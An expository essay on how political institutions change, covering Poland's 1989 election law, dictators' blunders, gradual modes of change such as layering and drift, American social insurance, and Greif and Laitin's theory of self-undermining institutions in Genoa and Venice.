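The communists looked safe because the two houses together would elect the president, and the 299 reserved seats would outnumber the other 261 even if Solidarity won the entire Senate. Party negotiators also gave small rural provinces as many senators as most large ones, because they expected more support in the countryside.

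According to RRCHNM's *Solidarity Comes to Power*, an account by an American history centre, neither side expected so lopsided a result. The Senate voting rule exaggerated it. Each voter could support as many candidates as the province had seats, so if 70 per cent of voters in a two-seat province backed both Solidarity candidates, the other 30 per cent elected nobody. The 35 best-known coalition candidates stood unopposed but still needed half the votes, and 33 of them failed because voters crossed out their names. The law did not say how to fill the empty seats, and Solidarity agreed that other coalition candidates could take them.

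Opposition leaders held back because they worried that shutting the communist party out would provoke its hardliners to act, perhaps with help from neighbouring states. Kennedy (2002) notes that during the talks important participants had admitted they did not know how neighbouring socialist governments would react. In July parliament elected the communist leader Wojciech Jaruzelski president with barely enough votes. In August the communists' two main allied parties, which held 103 of the reserved seats, went over to Solidarity. Together the three groups had 264 seats, and Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Solidarity adviser, became prime minister.

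*How Communism Could Have Been Saved* (Kaminski 1999) shows that the communists agreed to the election because they overestimated their popular support. Kaminski argues that both sides would have accepted another rule, the single transferable vote, under which voters rank the candidates and anyone who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat. In a district with ten seats, the quota is just over one-eleventh of the votes, so a minority of 30 per cent can elect three candidates.

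By a rough calculation, another electoral law could have denied Solidarity a majority. If it had won 70 per cent of the open Sejm seats instead of all of them, it would have had 113. Adding the 103 defectors makes 216, 15 short of a majority. Solidarity would have needed about 80 per cent of the open seats to form a government this way. The calculation assumes that voters and allies would have behaved much the same under another law. If the communists had lost less badly, their allied parties might never have defected, which strengthens Kaminski's case. But the economic crisis would have continued, and the communists would still have needed Solidarity's help with it.

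### Choosing rules without a forecast

Josephine Andrews and Robert Jackman studied how leaders choose electoral rules in *Strategic Fools* (2005), which covers western Europe in the early twentieth century and eastern Europe after communism. They observe, in a passage quoted by Treisman, that incumbents often "supported electoral rules that later eliminated them from politics". To choose the best rule, leaders need to know how many votes each party will get, how many parties will compete and how voters will respond to the rule itself. After a mass extension of the vote or the end of a dictatorship, they know none of this. Andrews and Jackman argue that leaders then rely on the little they can observe, mainly whether the present rule gives their party a larger or smaller share of seats than its share of votes.

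Britain's Liberals show the danger of judging electoral rules by their short-term effects. In 1906 they won 49 per cent of the vote and about 59 per cent of the seats. In 1917 and 1918, under a Liberal prime minister, David Lloyd George, the House of Commons repeatedly rejected proportional representation. By 1924 Labour had replaced the Liberals as one of the two main parties, and in that year's election the Liberals won only 40 of 615 seats with 18 per cent of the vote. In 1925 Lloyd George told a newspaper editor that he could have carried the reform in 1918 and that it was now too late.

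Experience did not help Polish parties much. They tried to win as many seats as possible through the electoral laws of 1989 to 1993, but *Do Parties Benefit from Electoral Manipulation* (2002) found that their efforts were "hardly rewarded". In 1993 a parliament dominated by opponents of the former communists required parties to win at least 5 per cent of the vote, and alliances 8 per cent, to enter the Sejm. The right then split into many small parties, most of which fell short. Two parties descended from the old regime won nearly two-thirds of the seats with 36 per cent of the vote. Kaminski, Lissowski and Swistak (1998) calculated that the former communists would not have won under the previous law, or against a united right.

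### How often dictators blunder

Treisman asked how many transitions to democracy began with such errors. He collected 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015, using eight definitions of democratisation, and discarded 46 that did not match any identifiable reform. For each of the other 270, he wrote a summary from historical sources and rated, on a five-point scale, how well the evidence fitted each explanation. He counted an explanation only if he rated it "probably" or "very probably".

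Treisman defined a mistake as a choice that gave the ruler worse odds than another feasible choice would have, judged by the real probabilities. A ruler who reasons perfectly from bad information can therefore make one. Treisman looked for ten kinds of mistake, including too much repression, too little repression, lost wars and badly handled elections.

| Path to democracy | Average share of cases | Range across the eight definitions |
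|---|---|---|
| The ruler chose it, with no clear mistake | 23% | 14–31% |
| The ruler fell without a clear mistake | 3% | 1–6% |
| At least one mistake contributed | 74% | 67–85% |

Mishandled elections or referendums, like Poland's, contributed to 22 per cent of cases on average. A second coder, who classified 14 randomly chosen cases from the same sources without seeing Treisman's results, also found mistakes in 12 of them. Treisman found at least two mistakes in half of all cases, so removing one would often leave the classification unchanged.

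Still, the 74 per cent doesn't show how dangerous mistakes are, because Treisman studied only countries that democratised. Suppose 750 of 1,000 years of dictatorship contain a serious mistake, and democracy follows in 30 of those years and in 10 of the other 250. Mistakes then precede 75 per cent of the transitions, yet the risk is 4 per cent with or without one. Treisman acknowledges the limit and makes no general causal claim. He judged whether mistakes mattered by asking what else the ruler could have done in each case. This method somewhat favours his conclusion, since a historian who knows that a ruler fell can nearly always think of something the ruler should have tried. The tiny share of rulers who fell without a mistake also suggests this bias.

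The categories also overlap. Treisman codes Poland both as a compromise between deadlocked groups and as an electoral blunder. Both descriptions are accurate, since the communists intended to share some power and lost nearly all of it.

### Parties that neither side wanted

Nobody designed the Catholic parties that Stathis Kalyvas studied, so they are not an example of failed design. Bishops feared that lay politicians would replace them as the voice of Catholics. Conservative politicians, who relied on local influence and loose alliances, did not want to depend on the Church or on mass organisations.

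In Belgium the process began in 1879, when a liberal government removed religious teaching from the primary school curriculum. The Church set up its own schools and a network of committees to support them, which gave it an organised body of lay activists. It then lent the activists' support to conservative candidates in a temporary alliance against the liberals. The alliance won the 1884 election by a wide margin, and the activists gained offices, experience and a political identity as Catholics. They now had reasons to stay in politics whatever the bishops preferred, and the Catholic party governed alone until the First World War.

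In Kalyvas's account, the parties later loosened their ties to the Church because they needed allies and voters that a purely religious programme could not attract. By organising its members to defend religion in public life, the Church had helped to create politicians with an interest in playing religion down.

### Do the powerful get what they want anyway?

A sceptic can reply that scholars favour rules that had ironic results and neglect the many that worked as planned. People who write rules usually have power, which they can use later to correct mistakes. Capoccia similarly argues that existing institutions can help incumbents channel, delay or prevent change, especially when incumbents control the timing of reform. Delegates to Mississippi's 1890 convention wanted to keep Black citizens from voting, and their rules did so for about seventy years. Albertus and Menaldo found that departing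 dictatorships often secured decades of protection for their property and their officers.

Mississippi's founders had advantages that Poland's communists lacked. They had one clear aim, could count the result at the next election, and had allies running the registration offices. Poland's communists were guessing at public opinion after four decades without a free election, and they lost control of the government within three months. Chile is a mixed case. Pinochet lost the vote his constitution called for, but the right's support in congress kept the constitution's protections in place long after he left. Designers seem to get what they want when the effect is quick and visible and they remain in charge of it. But their power may not persist, and it often doesn't in a critical juncture, when power is changing hands.

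Some choices that look like mistakes when judged only by the damage they did were sensible. Several post-communist parties passed lustration laws, which limit access to public office for people who collaborated with the old regime, although their own members had the most to lose. Kaminski and Nalepa (2014), in *A Model of Strategic Preemption*, explain this partly by the timing of elections. A party that expects to lose power can pass a mild law to head off a harsher one from its successors.

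### Unforeseen, discounted or taken over

Founders sometimes get results they did not want because nobody foresaw them, in which case the records of the time should contain no warning, as with Article 177. In other cases the records do contain a warning, and leaders went ahead anyway. In November 1991 the German chancellor Helmut Kohl told parliament that a monetary union could not last without a political union. A month later he agreed to the Maastricht treaty, which created a monetary union without much of a political one. Pierson (1994), in *The Path to European Integration*, had this kind of trade-off in mind when he argued that governments lose control of European institutions partly because they are preoccupied with short-term concerns.

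A rule can also be followed exactly and still frustrate the aims of the people who wrote it, because others now hold the positions it created. The American Senate is one example. When people deliberately turn a rule to new purposes, political scientists call it conversion. To guard against such outcomes, founders have to predict who will use the rule and what those people will want, since predicting its effects more accurately does little to help.

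Poland's election law failed in all of these ways. Although the size of Solidarity's victory was unforeseen, hardliners had recognised the general danger when they opposed legalising Solidarity in January 1989. Jaruzelski and his closest colleagues overcame them only by threatening to resign. The coalition received all 299 seats reserved for it, as the law intended, but the communists lost the government because 103 of those seats belonged to allies who stopped voting with them after forty years.

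## Gradual change: layering, drift and conversion

In the nineteenth century the British House of Lords was a chamber of hereditary aristocrats. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish it, but no government ever did. The Liberals cut its powers in 1911, the Conservatives added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour government removed most of the hereditary peers in 1999. The Lords now has some reputation for defending civil liberties, and no single short period accounts for the change.

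Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), argue against the dual model, in which institutions stay stable between brief junctures. Thelen had already objected in 1999 to explaining stability and change separately. Every rule benefits some people more than others, so its supporters have to keep defending it while its opponents look for chances to change it. Opponents find many chances because no rule covers every situation and the people who apply a rule are seldom the ones who wrote it. In 1964, for example, Congress gave the new Equal Employment Opportunity Commission very weak powers because a stronger version would not have passed. The commission's officials then helped civil rights groups bring cases, and judges read the law so broadly that the United States acquired one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

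### Four ways to change a pension

Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four modes of change by what happens to the old rules and whether anyone introduces new ones. A public pension can change in all four ways.

| Mode | Old rules | New rules | Example in a public pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Removed | Yes, in their place | The government closes the scheme to new workers and gives them individual accounts, as Chile's did in the early 1980s |
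| Layering | Kept | Yes, beside or on top of the old ones | Parliament adds tax relief for voluntary private pensions |
| Drift | Kept, but their effect changes because conditions do | No | The pension rises with prices while wages rise faster |
| Conversion | Kept, but people use them for a new purpose | No | Employers use disability pensions to retire workers they no longer need |

Displacement can be abrupt, as in a revolution, or slow. In China, market institutions competed with state planning, which shrank as more people left it for the market.

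Layering suits challengers who cannot remove the original rules. Social democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary private ones. Conservatives hoped the private pensions would slowly become the more important part of the system.

Drift requires no decision. Suppose a pension equals 25 per cent of the average wage and keeps pace with prices, while wages grow 2 per cent a year faster than prices. After thirty years the pension is worth about 14 per cent of the average wage, although nobody has voted to cut it.

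In conversion, people actively use existing rules for new purposes without changing the text. For example, Dutch employers in the 1970s and 1980s steered older workers towards disability pensions, which were more generous than unemployment benefit, although the law still reserved these pensions for people unfit to work.

How a change is classified can depend on the unit of analysis. The Parliament Act 1911 replaced the House of Lords' power to veto most laws with a power to delay them. This was displacement if the unit is the veto, but it was one of several amendments to the chamber as a whole.

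### Who can block and who can interpret

Mahoney and Thelen argue that the mode of change depends on whether defenders of the institution can block change and on how much discretion people have when they interpret or enforce the rules. Defenders may be able to block change because they are powerful or because any change needs the consent of many bodies.

They match each combination of answers to a type of person who drives the change. Insurrectionaries openly try to overthrow the rules. Subversives also want to get rid of the rules, but obey them for now and work from inside. Parasitic symbionts need the institution to survive, but exploit it in ways that defeat its purpose. Opportunists have no firm view on whether the institution should survive and use whatever it offers them.

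Jacob Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) had already presented a similar grid. Its two dimensions are how hard the political system makes formal change and how strongly a policy resists being turned to new uses. A policy resists when it leaves officials little discretion or has strong supporters. In every cell, Hacker's type of change differs from Mahoney and Thelen's.

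| Can defenders block change? | Discretion | Mahoney and Thelen | Typical agent | Hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Little | Layering | Subversives | Drift |
| Yes | Much | Drift | Parasitic symbionts | Conversion |
| No | Little | Displacement | Insurrectionaries | Layering |
| No | Much | Conversion | Opportunists | Formal revision or repeal |

Some cases fit Mahoney and Thelen's account well. Under Brazil's military dictatorship, advocates of public health care run by municipalities could not replace the centralised system, so they took posts within it and built up local services beside it. After the return to democracy, their model became the national one. Tulia Falleti, who studied the case, calls them subversives. Pierson compared such people to termites in the basement, because the effects of their work appear suddenly after years of gnawing.

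In the 1980s, France's Socialist government passed the Auroux laws to strengthen unions by giving workers more say in each firm. Employers behaved as opportunists, using vague passages in the laws to set up their own forms of worker representation, which competed with the unions and weakened them further.

Other cases fit badly, including some that Mahoney and Thelen chose. They illustrate conversion with the clause of the American Constitution that lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Lawyers used it to support labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights in the 1960s, and from the 1990s the Supreme Court read it more narrowly. But the Constitution is extremely hard to amend, so by their grid a vague clause in it should drift. Mahoney and Thelen can answer that a veto also covers reinterpretation, and that after 1937 the Court no longer wanted to block the New Deal's reading.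 But it is then difficult to judge how strong a veto is before seeing what happens. Hacker's grid fits this case better, because it predicts conversion when a text is hard to amend and easy to reinterpret.

Drift poses a similar problem for Mahoney and Thelen, who expect it only where officials have wide discretion in interpreting rules. The American federal minimum wage has stood at $7.25 an hour since 2009, and by 2025 inflation had taken about a third of its value. Opponents of an increase can block it in the Senate, but officials have no discretion over a fixed dollar amount. Hacker expects drift under these conditions. Mahoney and Thelen's own example of Japan has the same problem. The governing Liberal Democrats held on to power partly by neglecting to move parliamentary seats from the countryside to the growing cities, and the law left no room for interpretation because it fixed the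 number of seats exactly.

The word "drift" seems to cover both changes in the world around a precise rule and lax enforcement of a rule that depends on officials' effort, as when American administrations differ in how vigorously they inspect workplaces for safety. Mahoney and Thelen's typology fits lax enforcement better, because it links drift to high discretion in how rules are enforced.

Kenya's land titles are a case of lax enforcement. Colonial officials introduced them for European settlers and later extended them to Africans, and the new government kept the system after independence in 1963. Owners, lenders and buyers had reasons to uphold it, so increasing returns should have entrenched it. But in a chapter of Mahoney and Thelen's volume, Ato Onoma shows that swindlers exploited people's trust in documents by selling them forged ones, and that politicians offered to protect people's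 land in exchange for votes instead of stopping the fraud. By 2004 the titles had fallen into disrepute. Onoma disputes the view of many Kenyans that the arrival of multiparty politics in 1991 was to blame, because the courts had cancelled hundreds of titles before it was announced and similar frauds had occurred in the 1970s. Forged titles were worth more when more people trusted titles, so the system's success helped to attract the fraud that discredited it.

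### German apprentices

Thelen's 2004 book *How Institutions Evolve* follows German vocational training through most of the twentieth century. In 1897 the imperial government gave chambers of master craftsmen public authority to regulate apprenticeships and examine apprentices. The government wanted a secure class of small craftsmen as a conservative counterweight to the socialist unions and their party. The unions opposed the system.

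Large engineering firms disliked it too, because they trained thousands of workers but could not certify them. From 1908 a committee of engineers and manufacturers drew up standard job descriptions and training materials for skilled trades. In the 1930s, under the Nazi government, the chambers of industry won the right to hold their own examinations alongside those of the craftsmen. The craft chambers kept their powers, so this was a case of layering.

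Meanwhile, as Mahoney and Thelen summarise the argument, workers who had earned their certificates under the system joined the unions in growing numbers, which gave the unions more to gain from controlling the certificate than from abolishing it. The Vocational Training Act of 1969 gave workers' representatives as many seats as employers on the committees that oversee training in each chamber. By then unions were helping to defend a system that a conservative government had built partly to contain them.

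The German regime collapsed or changed in 1918, 1933 and 1945, but training in firms, certified by chambers, survived each time. Control of the training and the purposes it served also changed in calmer years. Under the dual model, we would expect large changes at the three dates and stability in between. The survival of firm training is consistent with Capoccia and Kelemen's view that a critical juncture for a regime need not be one for every institution under it.

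This history also shows a good deal of path dependence. In Britain, craft unions used apprenticeship to limit the supply of skilled labour and employers fought them over it, so neither side had much reason to maintain a common certificate. In Germany, the chambers had removed certification from that conflict by 1897. Each cohort of certified workers then added to the system's supporters, which is increasing returns in Pierson's sense. The early choice therefore limited later reformers' options but did not determine who would run the system or for whom. Mahoney and Thelen's grid has no cell for the German unions, because it includes only parasitic symbionts. The unions were "mutualistic" symbionts, who use an institution that others designed and strengthen it in the process.

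### American social insurance

Hacker studies an institution whose effect changed while its main rules stayed the same. Pierson had shown that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher mostly failed to dismantle their welfare states, because the programmes had created millions of beneficiaries who would punish politicians for cuts. Hacker accepts this but asks whether the same programmes still protected people against the same risks.

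In the mid-1970s more than 80 per cent of Americans had private health insurance, mostly through employers. By the mid-1990s fewer than 70 per cent did. The share of workers insured through their own employer fell from 66 per cent in 1979 to 54 per cent in 1998, and among the lowest-paid fifth it fell from nearly 42 per cent to just over 26. Congress had not repealed the tax exemption that supported this insurance, and the public schemes for the old and the poor remained in place.

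Part of the explanation lies in a 1974 law that dealt mainly with pensions. One little-noticed clause exempted employers from state insurance regulation if they paid their workers' medical bills directly. Large firms rushed to do so, which also freed them from sharing the costs of other firms' workers. Suppose a large firm has 800 workers whose care costs $4,000 each a year, and small firms nearby have 200 whose care costs $6,000 each. If they share one pool, insurance costs $4,400 per worker. If the large firm leaves, the small firms' cost rises to $6,000 per worker, and some will stop offering insurance. When states tried to extend coverage, the clause obstructed them, and large employers could preserve their exemption just by keeping Congress from amending it.

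Bill Clinton's health plan, the main attempt to close the gap in health coverage, failed in 1994 without a vote in either house. Capoccia and Kelemen might call this a near miss. But coverage under the old arrangement kept shrinking, which a researcher who recorded "no change" in 1994 would have missed. Hacker calls such cases politically mediated drift, because opponents of a larger state could get their way by blocking an update.

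American pensions changed mainly by layering and conversion. In 1978 Congress added section 401(k) to the tax code with little debate. Three years later a benefits consultant persuaded the tax authorities that it covered wages workers set aside for retirement. Employers then replaced plans that promised a set pension with accounts in which workers bear the investment risk. Conservatives encouraged this. After Reagan failed to cut Social Security, the public pension, some of them argued that they would first need a "parallel system" of private accounts that voters could come to see as an alternative. By 1998 the private accounts held assets worth almost a third of American GDP. So far they have not displaced Social Security. In 2005 George W. Bush proposed moving part of Social Security into private accounts, but Congress never voted on the proposal.

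Hacker's evidence on health insurance is stronger than his evidence on incomes. He reported that the variance of family income more than doubled between 1974 and 1998 and was about five times its early-1970s level at its peak. The economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Daniel Sichel later estimated, using a somewhat different measure, that the spread of changes in household income grew by about 30 per cent between the early 1970s and the late 2000s. That corresponds to a rise of about 70 per cent in variance, much smaller than the increase Hacker reported.

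Claims about drift need a point of comparison. Medical costs rose faster than wages, so coverage would probably have fallen even if nobody had lobbied against reform. Showing that the drift was deliberate requires evidence that a workable reform was available and that opponents stopped it. Clinton's health plan is reasonable evidence of both, although some Democrats in Congress also disliked it. Drift can be reversed. After Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010, the uninsured share of Americans under 65 fell from about 18 per cent to about 10 per cent by 2016.

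### Rules that nobody expects to last

Levitsky and Murillo argue, in Capoccia's summary, that theories of institutional development come mostly from rich democracies, where people can usually assume that officials will enforce the rules and that the rules will last. Path dependence requires both assumptions, and neither is safe in much of the developing world.

A lawyer might need five units of effort to master a new code that then gives her one unit of benefit a year. If the code has a 2 per cent chance of being scrapped each year, it will last fifty years on average and is worth learning. At 30 per cent it will last little more than three years, and she does better to build contacts in the ministry. Rules that few people invest in stay easy to replace, so Levitsky and Murillo expect them to change mostly by breakdown and replacement.

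Argentina's constitution protects the tenure of supreme court judges, but Perón's supporters in congress removed most of them in 1947, and each change of regime, in 1955, 1966, 1973, 1976 and 1983, brought a new set. In 1990 President Carlos Menem enlarged the court from five members to nine and gained a friendly majority. The court's founding explains little about its rulings in any of these years. Theories of gradual change don't explain much either, because a president who can replace the judges doesn't need to work patiently around them.

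Michael Bernhard examined whole regimes in *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence* (2015). In chronic instability, a juncture leads to another breakdown and then to another juncture, so no path forms. France after 1789 is an example. It went through two republics, two empires and several forms of monarchy before 1870, and no regime lasted twenty years. The Third Republic, which followed, lasted seventy years. Some French institutions were durable even while regimes kept changing. Napoleon's prefects and his civil code of 1804 outlived all of these regimes, probably because each new ruler found them useful and neither depended on who ruled.

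### Which model fits which institution

A defender of critical junctures can reply that gradual change takes place within limits that a juncture set. American employers could cut health insurance quietly because wartime wage controls had led them to provide it. German unions fought for seats on the chambers' committees because the chambers already controlled the certificate. This reply is persuasive when the limits are narrow, but weak for the House of Lords, whose thirteenth-century origins in meetings between the crown and great landowners hardly constrain what its members do today.

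Capoccia concedes that if people are always reinterpreting an institution, there is little reason to study its founding in detail. He thinks the critical juncture and gradual change approaches suit different circumstances, and calls for a better theory of those circumstances. Under some conditions, people would invest in an institution and expect it to last, which makes it harder to reverse. Under others, rivals could keep reshaping it in small steps.

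Hacker's comparison of Social Security with tax breaks for workplace benefits helps explain why some institutions keep their effects longer than others. Social Security calculates each pension by a detailed formula and pays it directly to millions of organised voters, and both its rules and its results have stayed fairly stable. The tax breaks let employers decide whether to offer benefits, and their results have changed greatly although the rules have stayed much the same. A founder who wants an effect to last therefore has reason to write precise rules and limit the discretion of those who apply them. Precise rules can still lose their effect, as the minimum wage does when inflation erodes it, unless the founder also includes a rule for updating the figure.

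It is hard to establish how often each kind of change occurs. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that only half of national constitutions since 1789 have lasted more than nineteen years, a replacement risk of roughly 3.6 per cent a year. Their figures cover only displacement, and only of whole constitutions. Jeroen van der Heijden and Johanna Kuhlmann reviewed a decade of research on the gradual modes in 2017, but the number of studies of layering is weak evidence of how common layering is, because scholars choose cases where something interesting changed. Counting statutes would tend to miss drift and conversion, which can transform a policy without new legislation, whereas displacement and layering usually produce new laws.

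## Institutions that undermine themselves

Kenya's land titles attracted forgers because people trusted them, so the titling system's success helped to ruin it. In *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, Greif and Laitin (2004) developed a general theory of how institutions can bring about their own end.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, treats an institution as an equilibrium, in which each person does best to follow the rules as long as the others do. But if nobody gains by breaking the rules, it is hard to see how the institution could end without an outside change, such as a war or a fall in prices.

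### Conditions that change slowly

Whether people keep following an institution depends on conditions such as their wealth and the strength of their rivals. Greif and Laitin call such a condition a "quasi-parameter" if people can treat it as fixed in any one year but the institution itself gradually changes it. For example, an alliance between merchant families may make them richer, which changes what each family could gain by breaking the alliance.

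An institution reinforces itself if these changes widen the range of conditions under which people would keep following it, and undermines itself if they narrow that range. Either way, people behave as before as long as actual conditions stay within that range, so an institution close to collapse can look the same as a secure one.

Reinforcement in Greif and Laitin's sense differs from Pierson's increasing returns. A public pension helps people live longer and lets them have fewer children, because they will not need their children's support in old age. Fewer workers then pay for more pensioners, so the scheme becomes worse value. Yet pensioners become a larger share of voters, which makes the pension harder to abolish. Greif and Laitin therefore count the pension as self-reinforcing despite its falling returns, but the reinforcement presumably lasts only while workers can afford to pay.

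People may not notice that conditions are changing, because they cannot observe most of those conditions and have limited attention. Someone who does notice must still guess what others will do, and the best guess is usually that they will act as they did before.

### A game that ends suddenly

Suppose two clans share a harbour. Each earns 3 in every year that both cooperate. A clan that cheats by seizing the harbour's goods while the other cooperates earns T that year, but this destroys trust, and both clans earn 1 in every later year. The clans value a payoff of 1 next year at δ today, where δ is their discount factor.

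Cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating now is worth T + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good as cheating if

δ ≥ (T − 3)/(T − 1)

When T is 5, the clans cooperate if δ is at least 0.5. If δ is 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5, so the arrangement holds.

Now suppose that each year of peace fills the warehouses a little more, raising T by 0.1 while yearly earnings stay at 3. After ten years T is 6, and cheating is worth as much as cooperating. A year later cheating is worth slightly more, at 7.6, and cooperation ends. Anyone watching the harbour would have seen eleven years of peace and then a sudden collapse, and would probably look for the cause in the final year. Capoccia and Kelemen would call this a tipping point rather than a critical juncture.

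Undermining also makes an institution more vulnerable to shocks. Suppose that a war makes the clans less sure of the future and lowers δ from 0.6 to 0.55. In the first year, when the threshold is 0.5, cooperation survives the war. Five years later, T is 5.5 and the threshold is about 0.556, so the same war ends cooperation. The war is the immediate cause of the collapse, but it has this effect only because the threshold has risen.

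In Greif and Laitin's own version, each round of cooperation lowers the reward for cooperating, while the temptation to cheat stays the same. The result is similar as long as the players do not foresee it. If they do, cooperation never starts. Nobody would cooperate in the last year before the collapse, because the other side will cheat the next year anyway. Then nobody has a reason to cooperate in the year before that, and so on back to the first year.

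The model thus works only if people are unaware that the institution is eroding, which is a strong assumption about families who had watched one another for generations. Greif and Laitin reply that people who notice the erosion can often respond in other ways, including by redesigning the institution.

### Genoa and Venice

Their main historical cases are the Italian trading cities of Genoa and Venice. Around 1100, powerful clans dominated both cities, and both governments kept the clans cooperating well enough for trade to grow.

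Elected consuls from the leading clans ran Genoa from about 1096. Peace between the two strongest clans rested on deterrence, because each expected that if it grew weak enough, the other would seize the city. Peace made Genoa richer and so more tempting to seize. The clans bought and fortified land, recruited followers among the common people, and taught their members to avenge insults to the family.

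An outside threat hid the effect for a time. From 1154 the emperor Frederick Barbarossa tried to regain control of northern Italy, and the clans had good reason not to fight one another. In 1164 wars in Germany drew his attention away, and Genoa soon fell into a long civil war. Greif and Laitin point out that the city had also faced little outside threat before 1154 and had stayed peaceful. They attribute the difference to the wealth and arms the clans had acquired in between. This comparison is their best evidence because the outside threat was similarly low in both periods, though other things may also have changed in those ten years.

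In 1194 the Holy Roman emperor needed Genoa's navy and pressed the city's clans to accept a new arrangement. The city hired an outsider, called a *podestà*, to govern for one year with his own soldiers and judges. The clans could trust him to oppose any clan that tried to take over, because the city paid him at the end of his term and a clan that had seized power would have had no reason to pay. The arrangement restored peace but gave the clans no reason to disarm, and they kept building alliances and followings. The commoners they had recruited gradually became a faction of their own, and in 1339 a popular rising made Simone Boccanegra the city's first doge.

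Venice already had a doge, and its clans had fought over the office for centuries. From 1032 the Venetians surrounded him with councils, and from 1172 he could not act against his councillors' advice. A committee drawn partly by lot chose each new doge. Selection began with thirty names from the Great Council and went through nine more rounds of lots and delegation, and no family could have more than one member on a committee. There were many other offices with short terms, so every important clan could expect a share of the profits of government.

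Venetian clans had little reason to arm because a clan's share did not depend on how many soldiers it had. Each clan also had something to lose if another took over. Over time the clans mattered less, and the system could survive worse conditions. The republic lasted until Napoleon's army ended it in 1797, so even a reinforced institution can fall to a large enough shock.

Greif and Laitin do not try to establish why the two cities chose such different rules. They suggest that wealth and military strength may have been more evenly distributed among Venice's clans from the start. If so, this could explain both the rules and the peace that followed, and the rules would deserve less credit for the peace.

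### Ethnic politics in Estonia and Nigeria

Their other comparison treats a country's main political division as an institution. In Estonia after 1991 and Nigeria after 1960, parties appealed to ethnic groups because people voted along ethnic lines, and people voted that way because the parties were ethnic. The quasi-parameter is the ethnic make-up of the population. A common index of it is the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different groups.

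In Nigeria the federal government shared oil revenue among the states, so a small group that could claim to be a distinct people had a reason to demand its own state. The country had three regions at first, twelve states by the late 1960s and 36 by 1996. Every new state gave people another reason to organise by ethnicity. The new states were largely created in response to ethnic demands, so federalism looks more like a second quasi-parameter than an outside condition, which is how Greif and Laitin treat it.

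In Estonia, about 30 per cent of the population were Russian-speakers, most of whom could not vote in national elections. Since Estonian had high status and helped people get citizenship and jobs, Greif and Laitin expected young Russian-speakers to assimilate. If a third of all Russian-speakers did, the index would fall from 0.42 to 0.32, and ethnicity would matter less in politics.

They presented this as a projection, so it is one of the few parts of the theory that can be tested against later events. So far it has held up poorly. Censuses recorded about 68 per cent of residents as ethnic Estonians in 2000 and 69 per cent in 2021, and in 2007 the government's removal of a Soviet war memorial set off riots in Tallinn. The census may miss assimilation among Russian-speakers who have learned Estonian but still call themselves Russian, but little of the expected change has appeared in two decades.

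### Policies that make enemies

Most studies of policy feedback, the effect of existing policies on later politics, had examined how programmes build their own support. Jacobs and Weaver's *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015) described three ways a programme in a democracy can lose that support.

Organised groups may suffer losses they did not foresee when they accepted a policy. In the European Union, farmers, fuel manufacturers and environmental groups all backed subsidies for biofuels at first. As production grew, its effects on land use and food prices became clearer, and some of the environmentalists turned against biofuels. Grace Skogstad found that the EU then reduced its support without ending it.

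Politicians can also exploit voters' dislike of losses. Suppose a reform gives 60 voters a gain of 100 each and 40 voters a loss of 100 each. The total gain of 6,000 exceeds the total loss of 4,000. But if people feel a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain, the losses count as 8,000, and an opposition politician has a strong incentive to keep drawing attention to them.

Dissatisfaction with a policy can lead politicians to seriously consider more alternatives. They tend to consider only small repairs to a popular programme, while people who lose from a policy have a reason to fund research into replacing it.

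The Affordable Care Act of 2010 became a test of these ideas. Its drafters scheduled several popular benefits early and some unpopular provisions later, expecting support to grow as it had for Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Oberlander and Weaver (2015), in *Unraveling from Within?*, asked why support had not grown. Polls in March 2015 still found 47 per cent of Americans opposed to the law and 40 per cent in favour, although millions had gained insurance. Its beneficiaries were scattered and less organised than pensioners, and Republican leaders gained from dwelling on its costs.

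Oberlander and Weaver left open whether the Affordable Care Act would unravel, and it did not. In July 2017 the Senate rejected a repeal bill by 51 votes to 49, and in September Republican leaders dropped another for lack of votes. Republicans had never agreed on a replacement that would not take insurance away from millions of people, so the list of workable alternatives had not grown enough. Later that year Congress did abolish the penalty for going without insurance, one of the law's least popular parts. Since then, most polls have found more Americans in favour of the law than against it.

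The law therefore had self-undermining parts but was not self-undermining as a whole. Later research fits this reading. William Hobbs and Daniel Hopkins found in 2021 that different parts of the law moved different groups' opinions in opposite directions and that the effects roughly cancelled out. Béland, Rocco and Waddan (2018) looked for both self-reinforcing and self-undermining feedback within it. Jacobs and Weaver had warned in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change* (2010) against assuming that positive feedback always brings stability and negative feedback always brings change.

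Cooperation in the harbour game stops as soon as one clan cheats, but a law stands until legislators repeal it, however much support it has lost. Oberlander and Weaver conclude that self-undermining feedback is rarely enough by itself to change a policy. Where many bodies can block reform, as in the United States, the usual result may be a bad policy that lasts for years.

### Can the theory be wrong?

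Once an institution has collapsed, a historian can nearly always find something it did that weakened it. Emigration from dictatorships is one example. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that a ruler's inner circle stays loyal because a successor could choose replacements from a much larger pool. If 10 supporters come from a pool of 100, each has about a 10 per cent chance of a place under the next ruler. If 40 of the excluded people emigrate, the chance rises to about 17 per cent, and the supporters risk less by changing sides. Greif and Laitin conclude that such a regime undermines itself. But many emigrants oppose the regime they leave, and the departure of hundreds of thousands of Cubans after 1959 arguably made Fidel Castro safer. If his government had fallen in the 1970s, historians could have cited the same emigration as proof that it had undermined itself.

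Greif and Laitin concede that their models keep a "tautological residue" until someone tests them on evidence that did not go into building them. They propose one such test. If Venice's rules weakened its clans and Genoa's strengthened them, marriages between clans should have become more common in Venice than in Genoa. They did not run the test, but marriage records could in principle prove them wrong.

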